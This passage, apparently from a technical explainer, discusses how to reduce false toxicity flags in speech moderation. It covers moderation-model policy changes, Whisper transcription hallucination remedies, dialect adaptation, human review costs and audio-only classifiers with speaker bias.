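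Changing the policy can also just make a model more lenient. Chance and Chang added a sentence allowing reclaimed slurs to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hostile ones. F1 for recognizing reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but some hostile uses will also have dropped below the threshold. Two of the other moderation models, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, could not be steered by instructions. Majumdar and colleagues likewise found that a version of Llama Guard given the full policy still performed worse than the general model it came from.

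Exempting particular words would not be enough to stop the false alarms. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, a 2025 study of language models' over-sensitivity in moderation, found that roughly half of the comments GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained no offensive term.

Running costs depend on how many clips the model processes. In Majumdar and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.5 cost $26 to $49 for 4,000 posts, many of them with images, or about one cent each. At that price, a million clips a month would cost $6,500 to $12,000. The service in the budget example could instead have the language model check only the clips its present classifier flags. Checking the roughly 64,500 benign clips among them each month would cost $420 to $790. But a second check can only remove flags, so if it recognized 67% of the toxic clips it received, the share of abuse caught would fall from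 60% to 40%.

### Repairing the transcripts

If transcription errors cause a large share of the false alarms, the developer should take the clips whose flags changed after the transcripts were corrected and sort them by type of error. Invented sentences, misheard insults and lost group names have different remedies, and replacing the whole transcriber may be unnecessary.

For text that Whisper invents over noise, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, compared several remedies. Their own method finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies invented text and subtracts it while the model is transcribing. They applied it either to all audio or only to audio that Whisper itself suspected of containing no speech. They also tried a speech detector that cuts out everything else beforehand, and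 a filter that deletes common invented phrases afterwards. The table averages their results for Whisper large-v3 over three collections of non-speech sounds and gives two figures for speech, one for clear audiobook readings and one for harder ones:

| Remedy | Noise clips that still produced text | WER on speech | Speech clips wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 4.1% / 5.9% | 0.04% / 0% |
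| Phrase filter | 44% | | |
| Speech detector | 5.2% | 2.7% / 4.7% | 0% / 0% |
| Subtraction, suspected noise only | 4.1% | 6.2% / 6.6% | 2.9% / 1.4% |
| Subtraction, all audio | 0.9% | 13.0% / 13.1% | 10.5% / 11.5% |

The speech detector looks like the best choice for most services. It let through slightly more invented text than the selective version of the new method, but it made the transcripts more accurate and rejected no speech, which matters because the classifier can't flag abuse it never receives. If a remedy discards 2.9% of speech clips, a filter that would have caught 240 toxic clips would miss about seven of them, and possibly more if abusive shouting is harder to recognize as speech than audiobook narration. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping doubtful segments for a second transcription or human review.

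Speech detectors also make mistakes. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, cite an accuracy of only 61% for a popular detector on one collection of environmental sounds. Instead of relying on a detector, they changed Whisper itself. They switched off the 20 "attention heads" in its text-generating half one at a time and found that 3 caused most of the invented text. They retrained only these 3, on 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts. The share of urban noise clips that produced text fell from almost 100% to 15.5%, while WER on speech rose by less than 0.1 points. Retraining the entire text-generating half removed nearly all the invented text but raised WER to 100%, which made the model useless.

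None of these experiments measured toxicity false alarms, but removing invented text should lower the overall FPR more than the gap.

Adapting the transcriber to a dialect can narrow the gap if many of the group mentions come from its speakers. In the earlier example, transcription errors caused false alarms in 4% of clips from badly transcribed speakers and 1% of other clips, which widened the gap by 1.5 points. If training on more recordings of the badly transcribed speakers cut that 4% to 2.5%, transcription errors would widen the gap by only 0.75 points. The developer needs transcribed recordings from that community for training and separate ones for testing, and should check that other speakers' transcripts haven't got worse.

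Sometimes the fault lies in the setting for how long a pause ends an utterance. Lin and colleagues point out that systems often base this on typical pauses, so they cut off people who pause in the middle of a sentence. If someone says "My uncle says", hesitates and then adds "women can't drive", the second half may become a separate clip. Allowing longer pauses takes almost no work compared with replacing the transcriber.

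Better transcription may help more in languages with little training data, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge, but it can also expose the classifier's bias against group names. The developer should run the classifier on corrected transcripts before paying for the new transcriber, and fix the classifier first if the corrections add false alarms.

Sending low-confidence transcripts to a person is useful when harmful errors are too varied for a single technical fix. If the service in the budget example sent a tenth of its 64,500 false alarms to reviewers who spent 15 seconds on each, the work would take about 27 hours a month, plus the time for correctly flagged clips. Reviewers should hear the audio so they can overrule both the transcriber and the classifier. But confidence scores are an imperfect guide, as the errors in children's videos showed. A second transcriber could help if the service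 sent a person any flagged clip whose second transcript fell below the threshold.

### Classifying the audio

The remaining option is to give the classifier the sound itself. The evidence that this reduces the FPR gap is weak, since the audio version of MuTox flagged much less of everything. But there can be other reasons to do it, as in voice chat on the game platform Roblox. *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (Liu, Nandwana and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that Roblox's researchers trained with information from text as well as sound. The text helps it learn what the spoken words mean, but it needs only audio when it is running, so the operator doesn't have to transcribe every conversation.

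Liu and colleagues report better toxicity detection in five languages, but this gain in overall accuracy doesn't show that their classifier raises fewer false alarms on group mentions. They note that voice toxicity depends heavily on what people say, so a classifier like theirs could learn the same associations with words like "gay" as a text classifier does. Removing the transcript would then eliminate transcription errors but leave the bias.

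Without a transcript, the bias would also be harder to find. There would be no text to correct and run again, and a moderator reviewing a flag or an appeal would have to listen to the clip. Swapping the group word would be harder too. Lin and colleagues explain that a speech signal carries words, accent, identity and emotion together, so editing one of these is harder than editing a word in a text. A developer could have the same speakers record both versions of each sentence, but this costs much more than replacing a word in a file.

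Audio also introduces biases against speakers. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that telephony compression degrades women's speech more than men's. Models also seem to vary widely in how much they stereotype speakers by their voices. In *AHELM*'s test, the correct answer was that the speaker's occupation was unclear. GPT-4o mini Audio gave that answer 86% of the time, slightly less often than the pipelines that never received the voice. Qwen2-Audio, a smaller open model, gave it 21% of the time.

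Before replacing a cascaded pipeline, an operator should run it and the new system on the same clips, with thresholds set so that both miss the same number of toxic clips, and compare their gaps in false positive rate. A second set of recordings, in which people with different accents and voices read the same harmless sentences, would show whether the new system has replaced a bias against group mentions with a bias against certain accents or voices.
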